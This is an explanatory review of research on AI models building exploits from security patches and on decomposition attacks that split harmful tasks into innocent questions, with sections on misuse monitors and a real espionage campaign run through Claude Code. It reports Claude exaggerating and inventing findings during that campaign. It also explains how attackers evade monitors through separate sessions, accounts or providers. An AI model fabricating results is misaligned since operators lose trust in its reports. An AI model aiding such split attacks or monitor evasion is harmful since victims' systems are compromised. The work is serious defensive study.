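In the third study, models that were not the most advanced still did well. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, the reusable components from which programmers build many websites. The researchers supplied the fix and the surrounding project but no vulnerability report, and checked automatically whether the model's output triggered the flaw. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws when the researchers simply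 asked it and on 58.4% inside their full system. The newer Qwen3.7-Plus reached 77.9% when simply asked and 85.3% in the best arrangement, at an average cost of about 12 cents per flaw.

So the newer model with no special help did better than the older one with a lot of help. The exact rates are less trustworthy, because the flaws the paper names date from 2018 to 2021, and the models' training data may have included exploits for some of them. Tran and colleagues answer that the simpler methods they compared would have benefited just as much. That is a good defense of the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show that the 85% is reliable.

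### Taking control

Crashing a program does not by itself give an attacker control of the machine. In the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues next asked whether the models could turn their proofs of concept into exploits. A successful exploit had to read a secret from a file that code on a web page should never be able to reach, and it had to work only on the unpatched copy. Mythos Preview built eight different exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

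The same researchers then tried Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the training data of every model in the test. All 21 were of a kind that lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take it over completely. Besides the compiled files from before and after the patch, the models this time also received a prepared comparison of the two and Microsoft's short public advisory, which states the type of flaw.

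Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It achieved a full takeover with eight, for about $15,700. That gives

$15,700 ÷ 8 = $1,962.50,

or roughly $2,000 per takeover. All eight came within 18 hours, as SecurityWeek reports. No other model managed one, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

The $2,000 figure is an average over the successes. Thirteen of the 21 flaws yielded no takeover, so an attacker who needed to exploit one particular flaw might have spent the money and got nothing. The figure also excludes the work of setting up the tests. Even so, $2,000 is very little for work that used to need scarce specialists.

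Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely, or less likely, to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these. Triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so this alone doesn't prove the ratings wrong. But one of Mythos Preview's full takeovers used a flaw with the lowest rating, "Exploitation Unlikely".

| Study | What the model received | What counted as success | Best results |
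|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, February: 100 Linux kernel flaws | The fix with its commit message, the source code and a test machine | A crash of the unpatched kernel, from the right flaw | 56 in a single run, 64 over repeated runs |
| Xiao and colleagues, June: 18 Firefox flaws | The code change without its test, a severity rating, and copies from before and after | A crash of the old copy only; for an exploit, reading a protected file | 14 proofs of concept, 8 exploits |
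| Xiao and colleagues, June: 21 Windows kernel flaws | Compiled files from before and after, a comparison of them, and Microsoft's advisory | A system crash; for an exploit, full control from an ordinary account | 18 crashes, 8 takeovers |
| Tran and colleagues, July: 190 JavaScript flaws | The fix with its commit message, and the surrounding project | An automatic check that the flaw was triggered | 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini, 85.3% with Qwen3.7-Plus |

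The last column is not a fair basis for ranking the models or the software, because the flaws differ in difficulty, the models were given different help, and the definition of success varies from row to row.

University researchers have since found a similar gap between triggering flaws and exploiting them, which is useful evidence because Anthropic sells the models it tested. In *CyberBinGym*, published in November 2026, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues gave agents 100 pairs of compiled programs, before and after a fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. An agent running GPT-5.6 recovered the flaw in 88 cases and exploited the program in 20. One running Claude Opus 5 recovered 85 and exploited 6, and one running Kimi K3 recovered 64 and exploited none.

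### How much the patch itself contributes

A model as capable as Mythos Preview may be able to find a flaw without a patch, so its 14 Firefox results don't show that it needed the patches. To measure how much a patch helps, researchers have to compare the model's results with and without it.

Wijayadi and colleagues did this for 20 of their tasks. The GPT-5.6 agent exploited two when it had only the old program and five when it also had the patched version. An increase is what one would expect, but three extra successes out of 20 could easily be luck. The patches in this test were also hard to read, since the typical one changed about 1,000 lines across some 30 files, with the repair somewhere among them. The researchers report that the patch sometimes led the agent straight to a usable flaw and at other times helped it abandon a poor lead and look elsewhere in the old version.

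Pu and colleagues took away parts of the help instead. They reran the Linux test several times, each time removing one thing:

- Without the debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, the success rate fell from 56% to 55%.
- Without specialized command-line utilities, it fell to 46%, a drop that might be chance.
- Without the commit messages, it fell to 39%.

The effect of the messages looks real. When the researchers removed them, the model failed to reproduce 23 flaws that it had reproduced before, and reproduced six that it had missed. When they repeated the original run unchanged, it lost 11 and gained seven. A weaker model, GPT-5.1 Codex, also did worse without the messages, but removing either set of tools did not make it do worse.

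Eight of the 100 messages described how to trigger the flaw, and 79 indicated only that there was a problem someone could trigger. When a message didn't mention a problem, removing it made no difference to the success rate.

This result measures how much Mozilla's advice to keep revealing comments out of security fixes would help. Following it would have made a difference in these cases, but the model still reproduced 39 flaws from the code change alone. The result also matters for adjacent tasks, because a model that repairs code for a user usually explains what it changed and why. If the Linux result carries over, that explanation could reveal much more than the corrected code does alone. A safeguard that allowed the repair but omitted the explanation would then reduce the leak, not stop it.

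A patch can also mislead an agent about the flaw it repairs. Pu and colleagues studied 13 flaws that the agent never reproduced and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one case, the fix and its message mentioned one kind of object in the kernel's memory but not the kind that was actually damaged, so the agent kept attacking the wrong one. The fix did contain a clue to the flaw, but using it required understanding the surrounding code.

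Some other results are weaker evidence about patches because the patch was not the only information available. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) reproduced 428 of 841 publicly catalogued flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each, but their system read the whole public record of each flaw, which could include an advisory with instructions for triggering it.

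### No refusals, and easier targets

Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Wijayadi and colleagues worked through programs that give trusted researchers access without safeguards. Both groups wanted to find the limit of what the models can do, which refusals would have hidden. None of these experiments was designed to measure whether a model would refuse, so their figures don't predict what an ordinary user would get from the same models.

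The researchers also asked openly for a proof of concept or an exploit, a kind of request that developers train models to refuse. In the Fable 5 case, the user asked for a repair instead. But refusing to turn the repair into an exploit would protect less than it seems to, because anyone who has the repair can take it to a different model. Tran and colleagues got good results from a model that cost them cents per flaw.

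The targets were also easier than real ones. In the Firefox test, the models attacked the part that runs web page code, separated from the rest of the browser. In a real attack, compromising that part is usually just the first step. The Linux kernels had a built-in checker that reports memory errors immediately, and the Windows machine crashed as soon as a model triggered a memory flaw. Both settings make it much easier to tell whether an attempt has worked.

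Wijayadi and colleagues measured the effect of one such simplification. They had compiled their programs without several standard protections against this kind of attack. These protections don't hide the flaw, but they make it much harder to exploit. When the researchers turned them back on and repeated the 20 tasks in which the GPT-5.6 agent had exploited the flaw, it succeeded in only two.

This may be one reason the laboratory results haven't yet shown up clearly in public records. In *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack.

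### Fixes that come before the warning

Users can't hurry to install a fix for a flaw they haven't heard of. Tran and colleagues surveyed the official list of CVE records to find out how often a fix exists before the public warning. Of 359,627 records, 31,935 linked to a patch on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and the researchers could retrieve the patches for 26,803. In 97.1% of these cases, programmers had written the fix before the CVE record came out. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147 days, so a minority of fixes must have come long before the warning.

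Firefox has a similar gap even though it updates itself quickly. For the 18 fixes in Anthropic's study, the median time between the public code change and its release to users was 19 days. In principle, someone with Mythos Preview who watched Mozilla's code could have had a working exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix.

The survey covers only about 7% of all CVE records, all for software whose patches are on GitHub. Commercial vendors such as Microsoft usually publish the fix and the warning on the same day. The date on a code change can also be earlier than the day it became public, so some of the gaps may be shorter than they look.

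The researchers told each model that the change it was given repaired a security flaw. An attacker who watches public code would also have to find the fix, which in a busy project is one change among hundreds and may have a deliberately dull description. Tran and colleagues assume that attackers do monitor projects in this way, and cite earlier researchers who consider it realistic.

### A repair that nobody has released

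When maintainers release a fix, they give attackers a clue about the flaw, but they also give users a way to protect themselves. A model that repairs unpatched code may disclose a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has fixed, to the user who asked for the repair. Other people who run the software can't install the fix, because the only copy is in the model's answer.

In some ways the released fix is more dangerous than the model's answer, because every attacker who is watching can learn from it, while the answer goes to one person. If that person maintains the software, the answer is the first step toward protecting everyone else. If the code belongs to the user and nobody else runs it, there are no other systems to attack. The answer is dangerous when a user submits code that other people depend on and then keeps the result private.

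The success rates from the experiments can't be applied directly to this situation. An attacker who sees a released security fix knows that the maintainers believed the flaw was real, but a model's repair comes with no such assurance. The model's repair may be easier to learn from, though, since it can be far smaller than an official update with a thousand changed lines, and the user can ask for an explanation. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

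The usual ways of protecting a patch don't help either. Brumley and colleagues suggested three: disguising the changes, distributing the patch encrypted and publishing the key once everyone has it, and speeding up distribution so that all users receive the patch at about the same time. Each is meant to let users update before an attacker can use the fix. When a model writes the repair, other users have no update to install, and the person who asked for the repair must be able to read it to use it.

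Repairing known flaws can expose unfixed ones. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that automatically repairs reported flaws. To test whether a repair is complete, the system looks for inputs that still trigger the flaw. Some of the inputs it found also worked against the official fix, and nine of the gaps they exposed were still open in the current versions of eight projects. The researchers reported all nine privately and are withholding the working inputs until each project ships a fix. A coding assistant that noticed such a gap during an ordinary repair would normally close it and return the corrected code immediately, whether the user was a maintainer or an attacker.

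## Experiments on harmful tasks split into permitted questions

A patch reveals a flaw in a single piece of text, so a filter that inspects the model's answer has access to the relevant information. The same filter lacks that information in a decomposition attack, because the answers are objectionable only as a set. Glukhov and colleagues worked out much of the theory. The experiments measure how much a user gains in practice and how often a safeguard could detect the attack.

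Researchers generally run them by having a second model divide a task into permitted questions and join the answers, and then scoring the result.

### A capable model and a willing one

In an early experiment of this kind, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually doesn't. They argued that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part, which the capable model will do, and an easy but harmful part, which the weaker model can do.

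The goal in the main test was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether each program did its job and contained the flaw in 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded 2% of the time. With the task divided between them, they succeeded 43% of the time. To check whether dividing the task was enough on its own, the researchers also had each model do both parts. Llama 2 then succeeded 3% of the time, and Opus still never did.

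That pairing gave the largest jump on this task. Mistral 7B, a small model that rarely refused, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. On a second task, writing attack scripts, the best pairing succeeded 22% of the time, up from 11% for the weaker model alone. So a doubling is a fairer summary of the study than a rise from 2% to 43%.

In the first test, Opus didn't reveal anything it would have refused to reveal. It wrote secure code, and the weaker model added the flaw. Opus contributed skill instead of secret information, so even a perfect filter on its answers would have blocked nothing.

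The evidence is limited because an AI model wrote the programming problems, another judged the results, and the models are long out of date. Jones and colleagues also didn't try hard to jailbreak the capable models, so they can't say whether splitting a task works better than disguising it.

### Questions chosen to be hard and refused

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, but they first needed better questions. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse test, so that test couldn't show whether an attack gets around refusals. Other tests were so easy that a weak model could pass them without help.

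So the researchers generated thousands of questions and kept those that met three conditions: safety-trained models refused them, weak models got them wrong, and strong models without such refusals agreed on an answer. Only about 1% survived, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and a further set on cybersecurity. They defined uplift as a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

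The weak model's score was close to random guessing. The table shows the share of biology questions that an attacker got right with each strong model, counting a refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers tried four jailbreaking methods and two versions of splitting, and the table gives the best result from each approach.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
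| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 82% |

Splitting worked clearly better than jailbreaking on GPT-5 and o3. On the other models, the two were close or jailbreaking did better. The GPT-5 result is the most worrying, because the model resisted disguised requests well but still answered 48% of the questions that came from splitting. Better training against disguised requests may therefore not prevent splitting.

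The rise from 1% to 51% exaggerates the uplift, though. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions scores well above 1%, and by the researchers' own definition, the baseline should be the weak model's near-chance score. There were only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. The "correct" answers are the ones that several strong models agreed on, and experts may not have checked them. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them.

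### Where the gain comes from

Splitting a question gives the models more steps and more text to work with, which often improves AI answers, so the scores might have risen even if the strong model had withheld nothing. To check, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues applied the same method to older questions that the strong model answers freely. Accuracy was lower than when they asked the questions directly.

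If splitting were a generally better way to answer questions, it should also have helped on the older questions. It made those answers worse, so the gain on refused questions probably comes from the strong model's knowledge, which the attacker can't get by asking directly. The control isn't perfect, because the older questions were also easier. The result also shows that a refusal can still be useful after an attacker has found a way around it, because the attacker gets a worse answer than a willing model would have given.

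A later paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding. A weak model directed a stronger one, GPT-5.2, through 12 cybersecurity puzzles, three times each. The weak model solved none alone, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in 44% of attempts when given the puzzles directly. When the weak model divided each puzzle according to a fixed plan, the pair succeeded in 28% of attempts, which fits the earlier finding. But when the weak model chose each step based on the previous answers, the pair succeeded in 64%.

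So dividing a task with many steps may help even when the stronger model would have done all of it. But the difference between 64% and 44% is only seven runs out of 36, and could be partly luck.

### The same pieces, delivered three ways

Attacks that divide a task usually also hide its purpose, so it is hard to tell which of the two defeats the safeguards. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated them by keeping the pieces of a task the same and changing only how the model received them. It tested nine models on two harmful tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the pieces were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session.

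Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces were separated further. This is good evidence that the models used context to recognize the task, and that separate sessions removed it. Two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were hardly affected. A run counted as a success if an AI judge found at least half of the items on a checklist, so many of the successful runs may have produced incomplete results.

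*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a test of AI agents, found a similar drop in refusals. Agents refused only about 2–6% of the divided tasks, and most of the remaining failures occurred because agents could not operate the services involved. Such failures will become less common as agents improve, so they are not reassuring.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that splitting tasks into innocently worded parts raised models' scores for actionable help by 0.86 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.25 to 2.03. The split tasks were compared with openly malicious requests, so some of the increase may come from the innocent wording rather than the splitting.

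### Six hundred goals and four AI judges

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these studies by number of tasks. They split each of 600 harmful goals in 12 fields, from bioterrorism to cheating in exams, into five neutrally worded questions. Eight models each answered all 3,000 questions, answering each one without seeing the others. A single model with its refusals removed split all the goals into questions and combined the answers, so only the answers varied.

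The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without refusing. GPT-5.2 refused outright in fewer than 2% of cases, but in another 19% it declined part of the request and still supplied something relevant. Liao and colleagues consider this the critical failure, because a model can flag the danger and still provide a useful fragment.

To compare two models, the researchers showed four AI judges each model's final text for the same goal and asked which text gave more practical help. A model won if at least three judges preferred its text. Within the two model families compared by size, Qwen3 and Gemma3, larger models generally beat smaller ones.

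This kind of judging can show that AI judges consistently prefer one text to another. Comparing two texts is easier than giving each an absolute score, and because the goal and the model that joined the answers stayed the same, the preference probably reflects how detailed the answers were. The judging can't show that either text would work, because nobody tried the instructions and a judge can find a confident mistake as helpful as a correct step.

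The judges didn't always agree, either. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 goals, but all four agreed for only 123. Their agreement was 0.07 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

The study's absolute scores are another reason for caution. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific a text was, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that knows very little, averaged 0.85. Either many of the goals needed almost no expertise, or the joining model supplied some of the content, or the judges were easily impressed, and in each case the scores would not measure real danger.

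The study also didn't compare splitting with asking for the harmful goal directly, so its results don't show how much splitting added. To measure real uplift, researchers would need to compare how well people or models do with and without the help, on tasks with checkable outcomes. The 2025 benchmark and the cybersecurity puzzles come closer to this, but they cover far fewer tasks.

Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better models to make such attacks more effective. Let R be the chance that the joined answers to k questions amount to something forbidden, and R* the same chance if the answers followed the patterns in the training data exactly. Let Δ be the average distance between the model's answers and those patterns. Then

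|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As a model gets better at imitating its data, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*. If the data contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous, R* may be high, and a better model then tends toward it. But the theorem doesn't imply that the risk must rise, and its limit is loose. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five questions the formula rules nothing out until Δ is below 0.4, which is hard to achieve when Δ covers a whole answer rather than one word. The theorem also doesn't account for refusal training, which deliberately pulls a model away from the patterns in its data.

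### Monitors that read the history

Split tasks are hard to detect for a safeguard that judges each request separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on questions from split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

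A stateful monitor judges a series of requests together. The one in the 2025 benchmark keeps up to 30 of an account's most suspicious questions and evaluates them as a group. This barely helped the trained Llama Guard, which improved from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. A history seems useful mainly to a monitor capable enough to reason about it. Keeping one requires only an extra model call and a little storage. However, false positives rose considerably for every classifier when an attacker's questions were a small part of otherwise harmless traffic.

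Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which reassess a conversation as each message arrives. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this design and several others on simulated conversations built from Chen and colleagues' tasks. One version of the 2025 monitor caught 94% of the harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones.

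Three of the studies compared a monitor that sees little with one that sees more:

| Study | Narrower view | Wider view | False alarms, both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | 78% caught, from the current reply alone | 96% caught, from the whole conversation | At most 10% of harmless conversations |
| Isak and Dressman | 45% caught, one session at a time | 75% caught, from the whole account | 4–5% of flags |
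| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 55% caught, one session at a time | 66% caught, across accounts | About 1.5% of harmless conversations |

The wider view won every time, though the rates in different rows aren't comparable, because the attacks and the definitions of a catch differ.

A 10% false alarm rate would severely limit how a company could use the monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 is part of a harmful split task, then out of 100,000 conversations, a monitor with the first row's 96% detection rate would catch 96 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About one flag in 105 would be right. A company couldn't block users based on these flags, but it could use them to decide which conversations deserve a more expensive check.

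The monitors also often gave warnings at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor did this in half of the harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed warnings came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. When the agent refused as soon as the harmful step came up, most monitors still flagged 28–48% of the conversations. Whether those flags were mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. The agent did nothing wrong, but a company might reasonably want to know what the user was attempting.

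Isak and Dressman's monitor records what users have obtained, regardless of what they say they want. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and the monitor flags any account that has collected enough of them. Harmless sessions don't remove anything from an account's record, so an attacker can't easily use them to hide the evidence. But the monitor can only recognize attacks that an expert has already broken into components.

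The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues groups similar sessions from different users and asks a language model to examine a group when enough suspicion has built up. These examinations are rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no added delay. The figures in the table come from a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. When the ratio was ten to one, the monitor caught 81–87% of attacks, with a false positive rate of about 2–3%. The researchers report that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a popular AI service would have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic than either test.

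The defense by Liao and colleagues first searches past questions for those that seem to serve the same hidden goal as a new question, then gives them to a classifier along with the new question. With five past questions, it recognized 59–77% of the harmful cases, depending on the classifier, and 86–95% of the cases it flagged were harmful. The search model is small enough to need little compute. It worked well at finding related questions among 50,000 real user queries, but did much worse when the researchers added unrelated questions that looked similar.

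When the researchers skipped the search and gave the classifiers five questions from the same task, the classifiers still recognized only 62–78% of the harmful cases. Better search alone would therefore not fix the defense. Some sets of questions may not appear harmful even when a classifier evaluates them together.

The extra computing that monitoring requires may be the easiest of these problems to solve. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor that reads a model's internal activity as it writes. It slowed output by 0.6%, using one additional graphics processor, and caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Those passages were harmful in themselves, so the detection rate is weak evidence about tasks whose parts look innocent. The larger drawback of the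 other monitors is the loss of privacy, because they work by keeping and searching what people have asked, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong.

### Activity outside the monitor's view

A monitor can only connect requests that reach the same company and that the company can link. An account-level monitor can't connect a user's requests across two accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that needing several accounts makes evasion harder, since new accounts may need new payment details or proof of identity, and switching between them can itself look suspicious. Grouping similar sessions across accounts also helps, and Anthropic has exposed at least one real campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. But after six people with full access to a cross-account monitor spent two months attacking it, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues concluded that a determined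 attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

No monitor in these studies can track a user across companies. If someone splits the questions between two providers, each sees only some of them, and neither may have enough to justify a flag. Companies could share information about suspicious users, but they would have to share customers' conversations, or at least conclusions drawn from them, often on weak evidence. None of the studies tested this.

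Sharing wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the weaker model, which anyone can download, did all the openly harmful work. The company behind the capable model would have received a request for an ordinary, secure program. Even a long history of the user's requests might contain only similar ones.

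## Records of real attacks: unpatched systems and divided tasks

The researchers in these experiments chose the flaws and wrote the tasks, but there are also records of real attacks. Security companies track how soon attackers use a flaw and how long organizations take to fix it, and AI developers publish reports on users they have banned.

### How the average attack can come before the patch

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, measures "time to exploit", the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, meaning that the first known attack came an average of one day before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average for 2025 at −7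 days.

The average can be negative because Mandiant includes attacks that came before the patch and counts their days as negative. Suppose attackers used five flaws 30 days before the patches came out and another five 16 days after. The mean is

(5 × −30 + 5 × 16) ÷ 10 = −7 days,

even though nobody attacked half of the flaws until they had a patch. The reverse can also happen. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis before a patch was available, yet the mean that year was five days after the patch.

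A falling mean is poor evidence that attackers are getting better at reading patches, because it also includes attacks on flaws that had no patch yet. In the example, the mean would fall to −11 if AI let attackers exploit the five later flaws eight days after their patches instead of 16. It would fall just as far if attackers got no faster but found one of those five flaws on their own, 24 days before its patch. For 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used before a patch existed (zero-days), up from 78 in 2024 but still below the 100 in 2023.

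Even when the figure is negative, some attackers may have read the patch first. An open-source project may publish a code change weeks before it releases the update, as in the Firefox study, so an attack one week before the release could have started from the fix. Attackers probably rarely did this with the three flaws they used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, because those flaws were in commercial products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

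The bigger problem is that time to exploit is based only on the first attacker. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before there was a patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more used it afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups also attacked the SAP flaw after its patch. Mandiant classes both flaws as zero-days and leaves the later groups out of its measure, although only those groups could have learned from the patches.

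Even the date of the first attack is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Google Cloud researchers considered their figures conservative because victims often don't disclose when an attack began and some early attacks go unnoticed.

### Different clocks

Other organizations publish similar figures but measure the time between different events. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites a series that starts at public disclosure. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long a flaw takes to enter the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these times, uses the earliest exploit found in any of six data sources.

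| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind of average and latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known attack | Mean of about −7 days |
| TechRadar | Public disclosure | First observed attack | Average of 44 days, down from 745 five years earlier |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | CISA adds it to the catalogue | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 days |
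| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US National Vulnerability Database | Earliest exploit in its sources | Median, with negative times counted as zero |

So 44 days and −7 days don't contradict each other. Rapid7's two figures also show how much the choice of average matters, since a few very long times can pull the mean far above the median. Zero Day Clock's median can never go below zero, however early attackers strike.

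### How long flaws stay open

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, the most common way in. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

People who repeat these figures sometimes change their meaning. For example, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43-day median a mean. Qualys, which supplied Verizon's patching data, reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each affected system separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only once the organization has fixed it everywhere.

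Abbasi's figure of nine days was the same as the previous year's, so organizations don't seem to have become slower at each repair, but they had more to repair. The number of cases in which a system had a flaw from CISA's catalogue grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of affected systems still had it, compared with 27% a year earlier.

The reports' figures, seven days before the patch and 43 days after, can't be added to show that attackers have a 50-day head start. One is a mean and the other a median, they cover different sets of flaws, and they may be measured from different events.

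The delays in patching mean that an exploit built from a patch would have many targets. Claude Mythos Preview needed less than a day for each of its Windows takeovers, but a human specialist who took two weeks would also have found many systems still unpatched. AI may therefore help attackers more by making it easier to work on many flaws at once than by saving a few days on one. Neither Mandiant's average nor Verizon's median would measure that effect directly.

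### What the dates leave out

The date of an attack doesn't show whether AI helped with it or whether a model had first refused to help. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Verizon found that attackers used AI at many stages, but mostly for familiar techniques. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents* quotes Verizon's warning that this assessment might already be obsolete.

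The warning was reasonable, because the most capable models in the patch experiments came after the periods these reports cover. Verizon's report covers incidents up to the end of October 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations up to the end of December 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so neither report can confirm or contradict its laboratory results.

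Some newer evidence suggests that attackers use AI to build exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google thinks it may have prevented the large-scale attack the exploit was meant for. But because a zero-day has no patch yet, this case isn't evidence that attackers are using AI to read patches.

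### The espionage campaign of 2025

AI developers can see what an attacker asked a model to do, which dates don't reveal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

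The attackers' system divided each operation into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents didn't have the wider malicious context. The system tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

This closely resembles a decomposition attack, but the attackers also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Some of the tasks, such as collecting login details inside a network, would look legitimate only to someone who believed that story. Unlike Isak and Dressman's experiment, the campaign can't be rerun with only one thing changed, so it doesn't show how much dividing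 the work helped the attackers.

It also isn't clear how much of the plan any one agent was given. Anthropic describes Claude as both dividing the attack into tasks and carrying them out. If a Claude agent divided the attack, it probably had more of the plan than the other agents and still didn't refuse. That would be a failure to recognize an attack, whereas an agent given one harmless-looking task may have had no sign of one.

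The attack was eventually detected because its activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. This fits the finding that monitors do better when they can see more of a user's history, but a slower or smaller operation might have gone unnoticed for longer. Over ten days of investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organizations. Claude's mistakes had also slowed the attackers, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work.

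### Criticism of the evidence

Security specialists objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders can use to look for the same attack. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein of Anthropic said he could not reveal all the evidence that pointed to China, according to CyberScoop.

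The missing traces make it very hard to confirm who the victims and attackers were. They matter less for studying divided tasks, because traces in a victim's network wouldn't show how the attackers had worded their requests to Claude. Examples of the requests would have been more useful, but Anthropic's report contains none. The method is at least plausible, because researchers at New York University had already built a similar system, according to CyberScoop. It used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

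### Divided work in later reports

Anthropic has since published two larger collections of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Verizon's report includes some of these results, so its findings on AI are not fully independent of Anthropic's.

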